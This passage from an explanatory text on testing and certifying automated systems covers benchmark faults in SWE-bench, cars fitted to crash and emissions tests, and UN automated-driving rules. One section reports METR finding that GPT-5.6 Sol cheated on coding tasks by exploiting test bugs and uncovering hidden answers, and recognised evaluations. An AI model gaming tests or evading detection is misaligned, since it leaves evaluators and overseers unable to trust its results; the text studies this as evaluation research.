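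A fresh search takes much more computing than reusing old cases. In the lane-change study, it took 400 runs per controller, compared with one run for each old case. Pretschner and colleagues acknowledge that a fresh search may still miss the worst case, and that there is no obvious way to show that a list of scenario types is complete. They think recorded drives are best used to find types of situation that the experts left out. Crash reports can help in a similar way, and *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) adapts them to a particular system, which is hard to do with a fixed suite.

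Separate searches also rule out a paired comparison, because each system faces different concrete cases. A tester can instead give each search the same number of runs and compare the worst margins found, which were 2.8 metres for B, −4.2 for C and −14.0 for A. But a single search can happen to find an unusually bad case and make a system look worse than the others, so the tester should repeat each search and report how much the worst margin varies.

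A fairer comparison pools the hardest cases from every search and runs all the systems on all of them, as in the table of nine results. For eight systems with 50 cases each, this takes 8 × 400 = 3,200 runs. A ninth system adds 50 cases to the pool. It has to run all 450, and the eight older systems have to run the 50 new ones, which adds 850 runs. This works only if the older systems are still available. Each design should also contribute the same number of cases. Otherwise a manufacturer that enters five similar versions would face unusually many cases chosen to be hard for its own design.

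The pooled rate, like any failure count from a search, does not estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. Testers should report it separately from the failures that each new search finds.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A test item can also be faulty from the start. Nobody may notice while systems are weak, because they fail many sound items as well, but faulty items account for a larger share of failures as systems improve. For example, if 82 of a suite's 500 problems are impossible, a system that solves 250 fails the other 250, and about a third of those failures are due to the impossible problems. A system that solves 400 fails only 100, and 82 of those are impossible.

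OpenAI found this pattern in SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents published in 2023. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the code as it was before the repair. Its solution must pass the tests that the developers wrote for the original repair, which the agent cannot see, and must not break anything that worked before. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented the 500 problems that remained after engineers reviewed 1,699, with three engineers independently checking each one.

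The review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the audited problems (59.4%).

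In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the description, so it rejected any solution that used a different name. In another 26, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. For example, one description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three bugs. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

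The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not review 362 of the problems. If o3 solved a problem consistently, the problem's tests must accept at least one solution, but they may also accept incorrect ones.

Weak tests can greatly inflate scores. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports on a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs, but its patches passed the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the repair for only about 61%. An agent can stop a crash by rejecting any unusual input, which also breaks legitimate uses of the program. However, some of the 29-point gap could come from maintainers' tests that reject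 good patches, since SWE-bench's faulty tests also came from the projects' developers. In one case, the study's scoring system failed a correct repair because a test file the agent had written clashed with the maintainers' file.

### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench's problems and their repairs are public, so a model may have learned both during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for this: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the answers and had 15 turns per problem to draw out what the other model had learned. OpenAI separately checked whether GPT-5 had disclosed too much. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given no information about the problem except its identification number.

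This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it does not show how much their scores rose as a result. GPT-5.2's results are a clearer sign of an effect, because it solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an "edit_only" setting from a later version of the software. The tests required this setting, but the description never mentioned it.

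Faulty tests can favor models that have memorized the answers. If a test accepts only the function name used in the original repair, a model that has memorized that repair passes, but a correct independent solution may fail because it uses another name.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these (27.4% of the public set) to be broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

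This estimate could also be too low, because the reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that passed the filter. The counts of 200 and 249 are not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own opinion of each task. The engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of the public set, compared with 4.1% in the agent review, so people may still be better at noticing when a test accepts incomplete work.

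The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. At 80.3%, the best model passed about 587 tasks, so at least 75 of those must be broken. It may have passed some because the tests were too weak, and others because it guessed what they required or remembered the answers. We can't tell which from the overall score.

OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these tests rank, but it also had a reason not to find faults, since it had created or recommended both tests. Its conclusion about SWE-Bench Pro has some outside support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set and classifies 15% to 24% of the cases as unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI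 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

### Checking items and correcting old scores

People who did not write an item should review it before anyone uses it to rank systems. They should check a random sample of the easy items as well as the ones that systems fail, because a review of failures alone will miss tests that accept bad work. For a coding problem, the tests should accept several different correct solutions and reject some plausible but incorrect ones. For a driving case, a reference driver should be able to avoid the collision, and a car that does not respond should fail.

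Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a similar routine at a software company. Its private suite has 65 tasks based on changes its engineers made to the company's own code. People validate each task, and the tests must fail on the old code and pass with the real change. Each task must also pass 11 automatic checks and a review designed to find weaknesses. Scripts carry out every stage except writing the descriptions, so Snowflake can rebuild the suite as its code changes. The company uses the suite to compare its own coding agent with rivals, so the rankings would be more convincing if an outsider had chosen the tasks.

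Every published score should include the suite's version number. Maintainers should update that number whenever they change a case, the pass rule, the simulator or the harness, and publish what they changed and why. Even a change in the instructions can affect scores. In the Northwestern study, telling an agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points.

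Old scores also need correcting, so testers should keep complete records of each run. The work required depends on the change.

| Change to the suite | Correction to old results |
|---|---|
| Removal of a faulty case | Recalculate the score without it |
| Correction of a pass rule | Apply the new rule to the saved runs or code |
| New starting conditions, simulator or harness | Run the systems again |

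Rescoring agents after removing faulty problems can reverse their ranking. For example, two coding agents might attempt 200 problems, 30 of which later prove faulty. If the first solved 150, including 5 of the faulty ones, and the second solved 152, including 17 of the faulty ones, the second ranks higher. Without the faulty problems, the first ranks higher, with 145 of 170 solved (85%) compared with 135 (79%) for the second.

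Scores from different suites should not be read as a single trend. Scale Labs, which publishes SWE-Bench Pro, reported that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 23% on it when the benchmark launched, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Without results on both tests, a reader might mistake the drop for a decline in ability. Maintainers should run several existing systems on both the old and new versions of a suite, preferably before their developers withdraw them.

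### When to retire a test

A suite is saturated when the best systems pass nearly everything, leaving too few failures to separate them. In a paired comparison, if two systems have different results on only five cases and all five favour the same system, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06. With six cases it is 0.03. So if the leading systems differ on fewer than six cases, the suite cannot show a significant difference between them at the usual 0.05 threshold, however many cases it contains.

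Snowflake's suite is close to this limit by one measure. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, so even a rival that solved all 65 would not have a statistically significant lead (p = 0.25). The success rate across all attempts leaves more room for comparison. For changes that involve both Java and C++, it is only 55%.

Driving tests can lose their difficulty too. Ruan and colleagues trained one of their driving systems on ScenePilot's cases and tested it on routes left out of the training. Its average collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. The suite now exposes few faults in that system, so the tester needs a new search aimed at the improved version.

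A tester can keep some items unpublished to help determine whether a rising score reflects better systems or exposure to the test. The tester compares results on these held-out items with results on public items of similar difficulty. If a new system improves by 20 points on the public items but only 5 on the held-out ones, it may have seen the public items in training. The tester should replace held-out items regularly, because developers may learn what they contain, by accident or through deliberate fitting.

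Maintainers should publish their rules for retiring a suite before they know which system will benefit. They might stop using it to rank systems when fewer than six cases separate the leaders, when reviewers find faults in more than a stated share of its items, or when systems can reproduce its answers. If saturation is the only problem, they can still use the sound cases for regression testing or as a minimum standard. For example, even if every car on sale can stop behind a stationary lorry, testing for this can still catch a software update that makes one fail.

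## When systems are fitted to the test

Developers who know what a test measures will design for it, even if no test items leak into their data. Suppose a car must stop behind a stationary lorry, and the lorry is always in the middle of the lane. A developer might tune the braking software for that position and neglect lorries parked half on the verge. If the scoring program registers only impacts on the front bumper, a car that swerves and scrapes the lorry with its door will pass because of this flaw in the scoring. A car could also recognise the test track and brake cautiously only there.

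When a car is tested on braking for a lorry, its score can rise because its braking has improved, because it was designed for the measured case, because it exploits an error in the scoring program, or because it detects the test. To tell these causes apart, the tester has to change one thing at a time. Moving the lorry sideways exposes a car designed for the measured case, and correcting the scoring program exposes a car that exploited it. To find out whether the car detects the test, the tester removes the signs that a test is under way and keeps the lorry, the speed and the road surface the same. A car whose braking has really improved should do well after all these changes.

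### Strong on the driver's side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced its small-overlap crash test. The car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h) with only the outer 25% of its front, as if one corner had struck a tree or a pole. Such a crash bypasses most cars' main front structure. The institute ran the test only on the driver's side because many cars carry no front passenger.

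IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports tests in which engineers moved the barrier to the passenger's side and crashed seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. The possible ratings, from best to worst, are good, acceptable, marginal and poor. Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the cabin.

| Car | Rating on the passenger's side | Difference from the driver's side |
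|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Small |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Structure almost identical, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches (25 cm) more intrusion, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off |
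| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches (33 cm) more intrusion, and the door opened |

Only one of the seven kept its good rating. The underlying paper, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), gives greater intrusion on the passenger's side as the main reason for the lower ratings.

Some of the differences have explanations other than fitting. The Encore lost its good rating because of its airbags, and IIHS thinks ordinary variation between crashes could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V. The supports for the pedals and steering wheel may also brace the driver's side of any car. The results for the other four cars are much better evidence that manufacturers strengthened the side that earned the rating. Only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked asymmetrical when engineers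 removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides, probably because the extra strength came from a different material or a few millimetres of thickness, so only a second crash could reveal the difference.

### What the fitting achieved

The same crash test also gives good evidence that fitting can make cars safer. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models in response to the small-overlap test, and nearly three-quarters of these models then earned a good rating. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if this let them improve more models quickly, which was reasonable because only the driver's seat is always occupied. However, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes of all kinds in the United States in 2014, so the passenger side also needed attention soon.

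A stronger pillar protects the driver in a real crash of this kind. The 2016 study did not compare death rates on the road, so it cannot show how many lives the changes saved. But less intrusion means a lower risk of serious injury, and manufacturers could reduce intrusion only by changing the car.

IIHS also ran an older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the front, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both cars did well enough for a good rating, although the RAV4 had done badly in the small-overlap test. IIHS was not surprised, because many models are sold worldwide and face a similar test on the right-hand side in countries where the driver sits there. Manufacturers had fitted their cars to the older test too, but the versions used in different countries together covered both sides.

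IIHS began testing small overlap crashes on the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. FenderBender (2018), a trade magazine, reported that five of seven small SUVs in a new round earned good ratings. The rise from one in seven to five in seven is weak statistical evidence because the samples are small (p ≈ 0.10, Fisher's exact test) and may not include the same models. One would expect such a rise if manufacturers responded to the new rating as they had to the old one.

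### Clean in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of machines that detected when they were being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Their software turned on the full emission controls only during an official test. In ordinary driving, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health.

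In the official emissions test, a car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and up and down a mountain in California. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the state regulator's laboratory.

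| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except on the mountain route (about 10 times the limit) |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The news service of West Virginia University, where the team worked, later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens (WVU Today, 2015).

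Cold engines could not explain the gap, because the road trips began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx. The team had also checked the cars and found no fault codes. But the results for the third car show why a gap alone does not prove that a car recognises the test. It met the limit on most routes but exceeded it tenfold on the mountain. Emission controls designed only for the speeds and loads of the laboratory test could produce a similar gap without any software to detect the test. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars.

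In September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that American law calls a defeat device. According to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure.

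Regulators then found similar software in Volkswagen's 3-litre engines. According to DieselNet's *US EPA finds illegal emission strategy in Volkswagen 3 L engines* (2015), the car used low-NOx settings when it detected the start of the official test. A timer switched these settings off one second after the test's 1,370-second initial phases, and the emission controls immediately became less effective. A car that started in any other way never used the low-NOx settings. Nothing about the engine or the road requires a change at that exact moment, so the timing is strong evidence that the software was fitted to the test.

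Other manufacturers' cars had large gaps too. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which commissioned the West Virginia study, later examined 1,400 government tests of European diesel cars approved before on-road testing became compulsory. The ICCT judged emissions suspicious in 85% of tests on cars built to the Euro 5 standard and in 77% of tests on early cars built to the next standard, Euro 6. It considers a prohibited device almost certain when emissions pass a higher threshold, as they did in about 42% of the tests. High emissions are weaker evidence than the timer in Volkswagen's software, but these figures are so large that it is implausible the problem was limited to one company.

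### Taking the test onto the road

The European Commission had begun work on a better test in 2007, well before the scandal. Weiss, Bonnel and colleagues (2013), in *A complementary emissions test for light-duty vehicles*, compared two options. A laboratory could generate a random sequence of speeds for each test, or testers could drive the car on public roads with portable instruments. Laboratories already owned the equipment for random sequences, but the researchers expected road tests to work better because they cover a wider range of driving and may be harder for a car to detect. Even with random speeds, a car on rollers might detect the test because its steering wheel need not turn.

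Since September 2017, new models in the European Union have had to pass both an improved laboratory test and a road test. The Euro 6 laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times that amount, or 168 milligrams. The multiple later fell to 1.43 (114 milligrams) and then to 1.1 (88 milligrams) as portable instruments became more accurate.

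The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief by European Commission scientists, reports the results of their road tests on 117 cars. Most of the diesels approved under the old rules had emissions of up to several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits. Manufacturers had fitted their cars to this test too, but to do so they had to install emission controls that work across the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles in the rules.

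These results do not show how the cars behave outside those conditions. Roadside instruments, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, provide an independent check, but their findings differ. GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* describes measurements from Edinburgh and Glasgow in October 2021, in which most diesels approved under the new rules still emitted too much despite a significant improvement. TU Dresden (2025) concludes from measurements across Europe from 2013 to 2023 that the road test finally brought diesel cars into line with the requirements. Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not*, ask whether the newest diesels emit too little for roadside instruments to measure reliably.

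The choice of limit may explain part of the disagreement. A car that emits 150 milligrams per kilometre exceeds the laboratory limit of 80 but complies with the first road limit of 168. All three sources agree that emissions fell a great deal after the road test became compulsory.

### A horizon of 11 hours or 270

A software agent's scoring program is often easier to exploit than the physical measurements in a car test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

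METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, the model uncovered information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs:

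| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved any of those 40 tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding the runs assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the other 60, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. When METR discarded such runs, it also lost all its data for several of the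 long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on METR having noticed the cheating, because any exploit it missed counts as an honest success. The best remedy would be to fix the tasks and rerun them. In the meantime, METR relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks. It also noted that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

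Language models can also recognise evaluations, and METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, although it published no rate.

This makes a fall in detected cheating hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company. If a later model appears to misbehave much less, it may be more honest, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that outsiders cannot tell which is true from a conventional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

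### Making a test harder to fit

One countermeasure is to publish the range of each parameter but draw the values only after developers have submitted their systems. A car tuned to handle only 60% of the range would have less than a 1% chance of passing ten independent draws (0.6¹⁰ = 0.006). Random draws are less effective at exposing narrow weaknesses. A car that fails in 5% of the range would pass ten draws 60% of the time, and the tester would need 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding the failure.

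All systems in a comparison should face the same randomly drawn test conditions. If IIHS had tossed a coin to choose which side of each car to crash, a manufacturer that strengthened only the driver's side would have risked a bad result, but two cars crashed on different sides would not have been comparable. Crashing both sides solves this but requires a second car of each model.

Held-out cases can show how far a system depends on familiar conditions. The passenger's side was in effect a held-out case in 2016, because manufacturers had no rating to gain there. It stopped being one once IIHS announced a rating for it. Held-out cases also do little about a flawed scoring program, since a model that can exploit it on public tasks can probably do so on new ones. To catch such exploits, the tester has to examine the records of the runs, especially those with unexpectedly high scores.

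Surprise retests are better at exposing systems that recognise a standard procedure. On 25 September 2015, American regulators told manufacturers that they would add unfamiliar driving patterns to the official test. By 2 November, the California regulator had used these patterns on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg and found behaviour like that of cars with known defeat devices (California Air Resources Board, 2015). The Touareg also failed an ordinary certification test, so the unfamiliar patterns were not the only evidence against it. The process took just over five weeks, whereas cars with such software had already been on sale for years.

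Retests work best on products that customers already own, because a manufacturer can prepare the ones it supplies for testing. Lindell (2025) reports in *In-Service Conformity Report 2024* that the Swedish authorities tested 55 cars already in use and 54 passed. Because manufacturers know about these checks, the result is evidence that the cars comply with the known rules, but not that they would pass an unfamiliar test.

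Field data can reveal a system fitted to a test by any of these methods, because its advantage shrinks or disappears in ordinary use. But the evidence arrives after people have been exposed to the harm, and it is slow to interpret because conditions vary and serious failures are rare. Field data are therefore a good check on whether the test measures the right thing, but a slow way to catch a particular developer fitting a system to it.

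### How much to keep secret

After the Volkswagen scandal, EPA official Christopher Grundler said of the agency's new checks, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," according to Good Morning America. Keeping tests secret is sensible for an investigation but would be a poor policy for a minimum standard, because a manufacturer that does not know what its car must do cannot design for the requirement or show that a tester applied it wrongly.

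Secrecy also lets the tester be unfair. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) warns that a tester could make a car pass or fail by driving in an extreme way, and sets limits on how testers may drive. The limits are public, but traffic, weather and the driver's decisions make every trip different. Manufacturers know the standard but cannot predict the exact test, so the procedure does not have to be secret.

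Outsiders need enough information to check the result. The West Virginia team could detect the gap because the emission limit was public and the cars were in use on ordinary roads. The team received about $69,000 for the project, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), and Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the team's work with raising the questions that led regulators to the software.

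Tests of AI models can be harder to check independently. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

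A shared test can meet most of these needs if the organisers publish the requirement, the parameter ranges and the scoring rules in advance, and keep only the selected cases secret until every system has run. They can give the list of cases to an independent body beforehand, to prove that they did not change it to suit a competitor. Afterwards they should release the cases and the records of the runs, so that developers can dispute a verdict and outsiders can look for flaws in the scoring. Because the released cases are no longer secret, the organisers have to pay for new ones before the next assessment.

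## Using test results in safety certification

Even when nobody has fitted a system to a test, good results do not automatically justify letting it operate among the public. A certificate covers every trip the system will make, while the results come from a few hundred or a few thousand runs. The inference from "passed the suite" to "safe enough to deploy" depends on five premises:

- The situations in the test represent those the system will meet in use.
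- Results from the test environment hold in the real setting.
- The pass rule separates harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour.
- The operator deploys the same version that passed.
- The number and choice of runs support the claimed failure rate.

A perfect score is weak evidence of safety if any of the premises linking the score to safety is false. For example, a software update can make the deployed system different from the one tested without changing any recorded result. A test report usually contains evidence for only some of the premises, so the applicant has to supply evidence for the others. A safety case sets out all the premises so that a reviewer can challenge each one.

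### A safety case for a delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on a town's pavements. Each robot passes about 50 pedestrians per delivery. The town will allow the robots only if they injure fewer than one pedestrian per 100,000 deliveries, which is one injury in 5 million encounters.

By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 300,000 deliveries without an injury. The company therefore makes two separate claims, that a robot touches a pedestrian in fewer than 1 of every 100,000 encounters and that fewer than 1 in 50 of these contacts cause an injury. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than 1 injury in 5 million encounters. The first claim is supported by 300,000 encounters without contact, or 6,000 deliveries, and the second by 150 impact tests without a dangerous force. Each claim has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.

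| Premise | Evidence | How the premise could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The situations represent use | A survey of the routes, and 400 standard simulated encounters that include wheelchairs, white canes and running children | The company surveyed the routes during the school holidays |
| The environment is credible | 40 matched runs in the simulator and on a real pavement | None of the matched runs was on wet leaves |
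| The pass rule matches harm | 150 impacts with a dummy, all below a force limit taken from injury research | The dummy represents a healthy adult, and a frail person might fall |
| The tested version is the deployed one | A software check on every robot, and a rule for repeating tests after an update | A mechanic fits replacement tyres with less grip |
| The sample supports the rate | 300,000 encounters on the street without a contact | Remote supervisors stopped the robot before some contacts |

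The 400 standard encounters are the only shared test in the table. On their own, they could at best support a claim that the contact rate is below 0.75%, which is 750 times the claimed limit. They are useful because they show how the robot responds to people it might rarely meet in 6,000 deliveries.

If the supervisors prevented four contacts during the trial, the company should count those four, because it cannot assume that a supervisor will always be watching. The 95% upper limit would then rise from 1 to about 3 contacts per 100,000 encounters, and the company would not have shown what it claimed. The argument also omits the hazard of a blind pedestrian tripping over a robot that has correctly stopped. The company would miss such an injury if it recorded only the robot's own collisions.

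The company that builds a robot may not be the one that operates it. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering firm, proposed separate safety case reports for one class of automated vehicle. The manufacturer would submit one for the system, supported by impact tests, and the operator would submit one for the deployment, supported by a route survey. Each report would also have to state what it assumes about the other party's work. For instance, if the manufacturer assumes the cameras are clean, the operator needs a cleaning routine.

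### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving. Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, even if a person has to take over outside it. They cover road vehicles such as cars, buses and lorries, so the pavement robot would still need local approval.

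The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems have largely the same technical requirements, but their legal effects differ. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. An approval from one participating country is valid in the others. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and it is a template for national rules. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, says that each member is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the regulation, and to give written notice if it decides it cannot.

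The dates of effect also differ. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reproduces the record of the June vote. Twelve members, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted to establish the Global Technical Regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The regulation binds no manufacturer until a country puts it into national law.

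In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object to the new UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, it will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. No manufacturer can obtain an approval under it before then. It will not apply in countries that object or opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for the UN Regulation.

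### What a manufacturer has to show

Both sets of rules require a safety management system, which is a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads, show that its test tools are credible, and combine the evidence in a safety case. After the vehicles go on sale, it must monitor them and report serious events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that there is no "single, bright-line performance metric". The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the March 2026 session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

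The general standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A guidance proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they define and apply this comparison, and does not presume that any approach is better than another. One manufacturer could compare crash rates, while another could replay dangerous situations with a simulated reference driver. These methods can give different results. In the CARS experiments, the choice of reference driver determined whether the car was at fault in about a quarter of collisions.

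The manufacturer also sets its own targets for coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph that requires the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD is the operational design domain). Assessors then judge whether the simulation, track and road results together cover enough. Under the paragraphs Foretellix quotes, a large mileage will not be enough without an account of the situations it included. Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, goes further and concludes that miles driven do not count as evidence, but the same paragraphs include real-world testing among the three kinds of evidence.

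Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) suggests measuring coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and compliance with road rules. It adds that none of these is enough alone.

An amendment adopted with the Global Technical Regulation, and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The maker of the simulator with the weak brakes, described earlier, would have to state the speeds at which its stopping distances were accurate.

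Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. Under the draft guidance, they should choose scenarios with the manufacturer's safety claims in mind. The scenarios can be within the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, and some of the tests can be virtual. If a collision occurs during confirmatory or real-world testing, the manufacturer has to analyse its cause and, if the driving system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem in the final version. The Michigan competency test, by contrast, fails a car on the skill being tested after one collision. The UN approach makes better use of the information from a collision, but it also lets the manufacturer explain away a bad result.

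Finding the cause may be difficult in cars that use one neural network for the whole driving task. A Japanese paper of 2 October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, raises this problem and proposes considering specific requirements for such systems. A British paper of 30 September identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching instruction for assessors, and instructions that have no matching requirement. An assessor could therefore complete every listed check without examining something the manufacturer is required to do.

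### The specified tests of Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, so it is misleading for Inside Global Tech to group automated lane keeping with driver assistance.

The regulation gives formulas for some situations. When another car cuts in, for example, the automated car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is greater than

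v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. At 20 metres per second, it is 2.02 seconds, or about 40 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

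A manufacturer can design for this rule, and an authority can measure whether a car meets it. But the formula covers only cut-ins. According to the text of Regulation 157 on the legal database Lexploria, the manufacturer must therefore demonstrate compliance through both the specified tests and an inspection of its safety approach, particularly for conditions that the tests leave out. Regulation 185 differs in emphasis, relying mainly on the safety case and using tests to check it, while Regulation 157 sets limits for a few named events and uses an audit for the rest.

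The change follows from the wider scope. Lane keeping on a motorway involves few kinds of encounter, but a car in a city also meets cyclists, roadworks, police officers directing traffic and children between parked vehicles, and nobody has a formula for each of these situations. The European Union had already moved in this direction with its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, which combines safety management and data from vehicles in use with parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for virtual tests.

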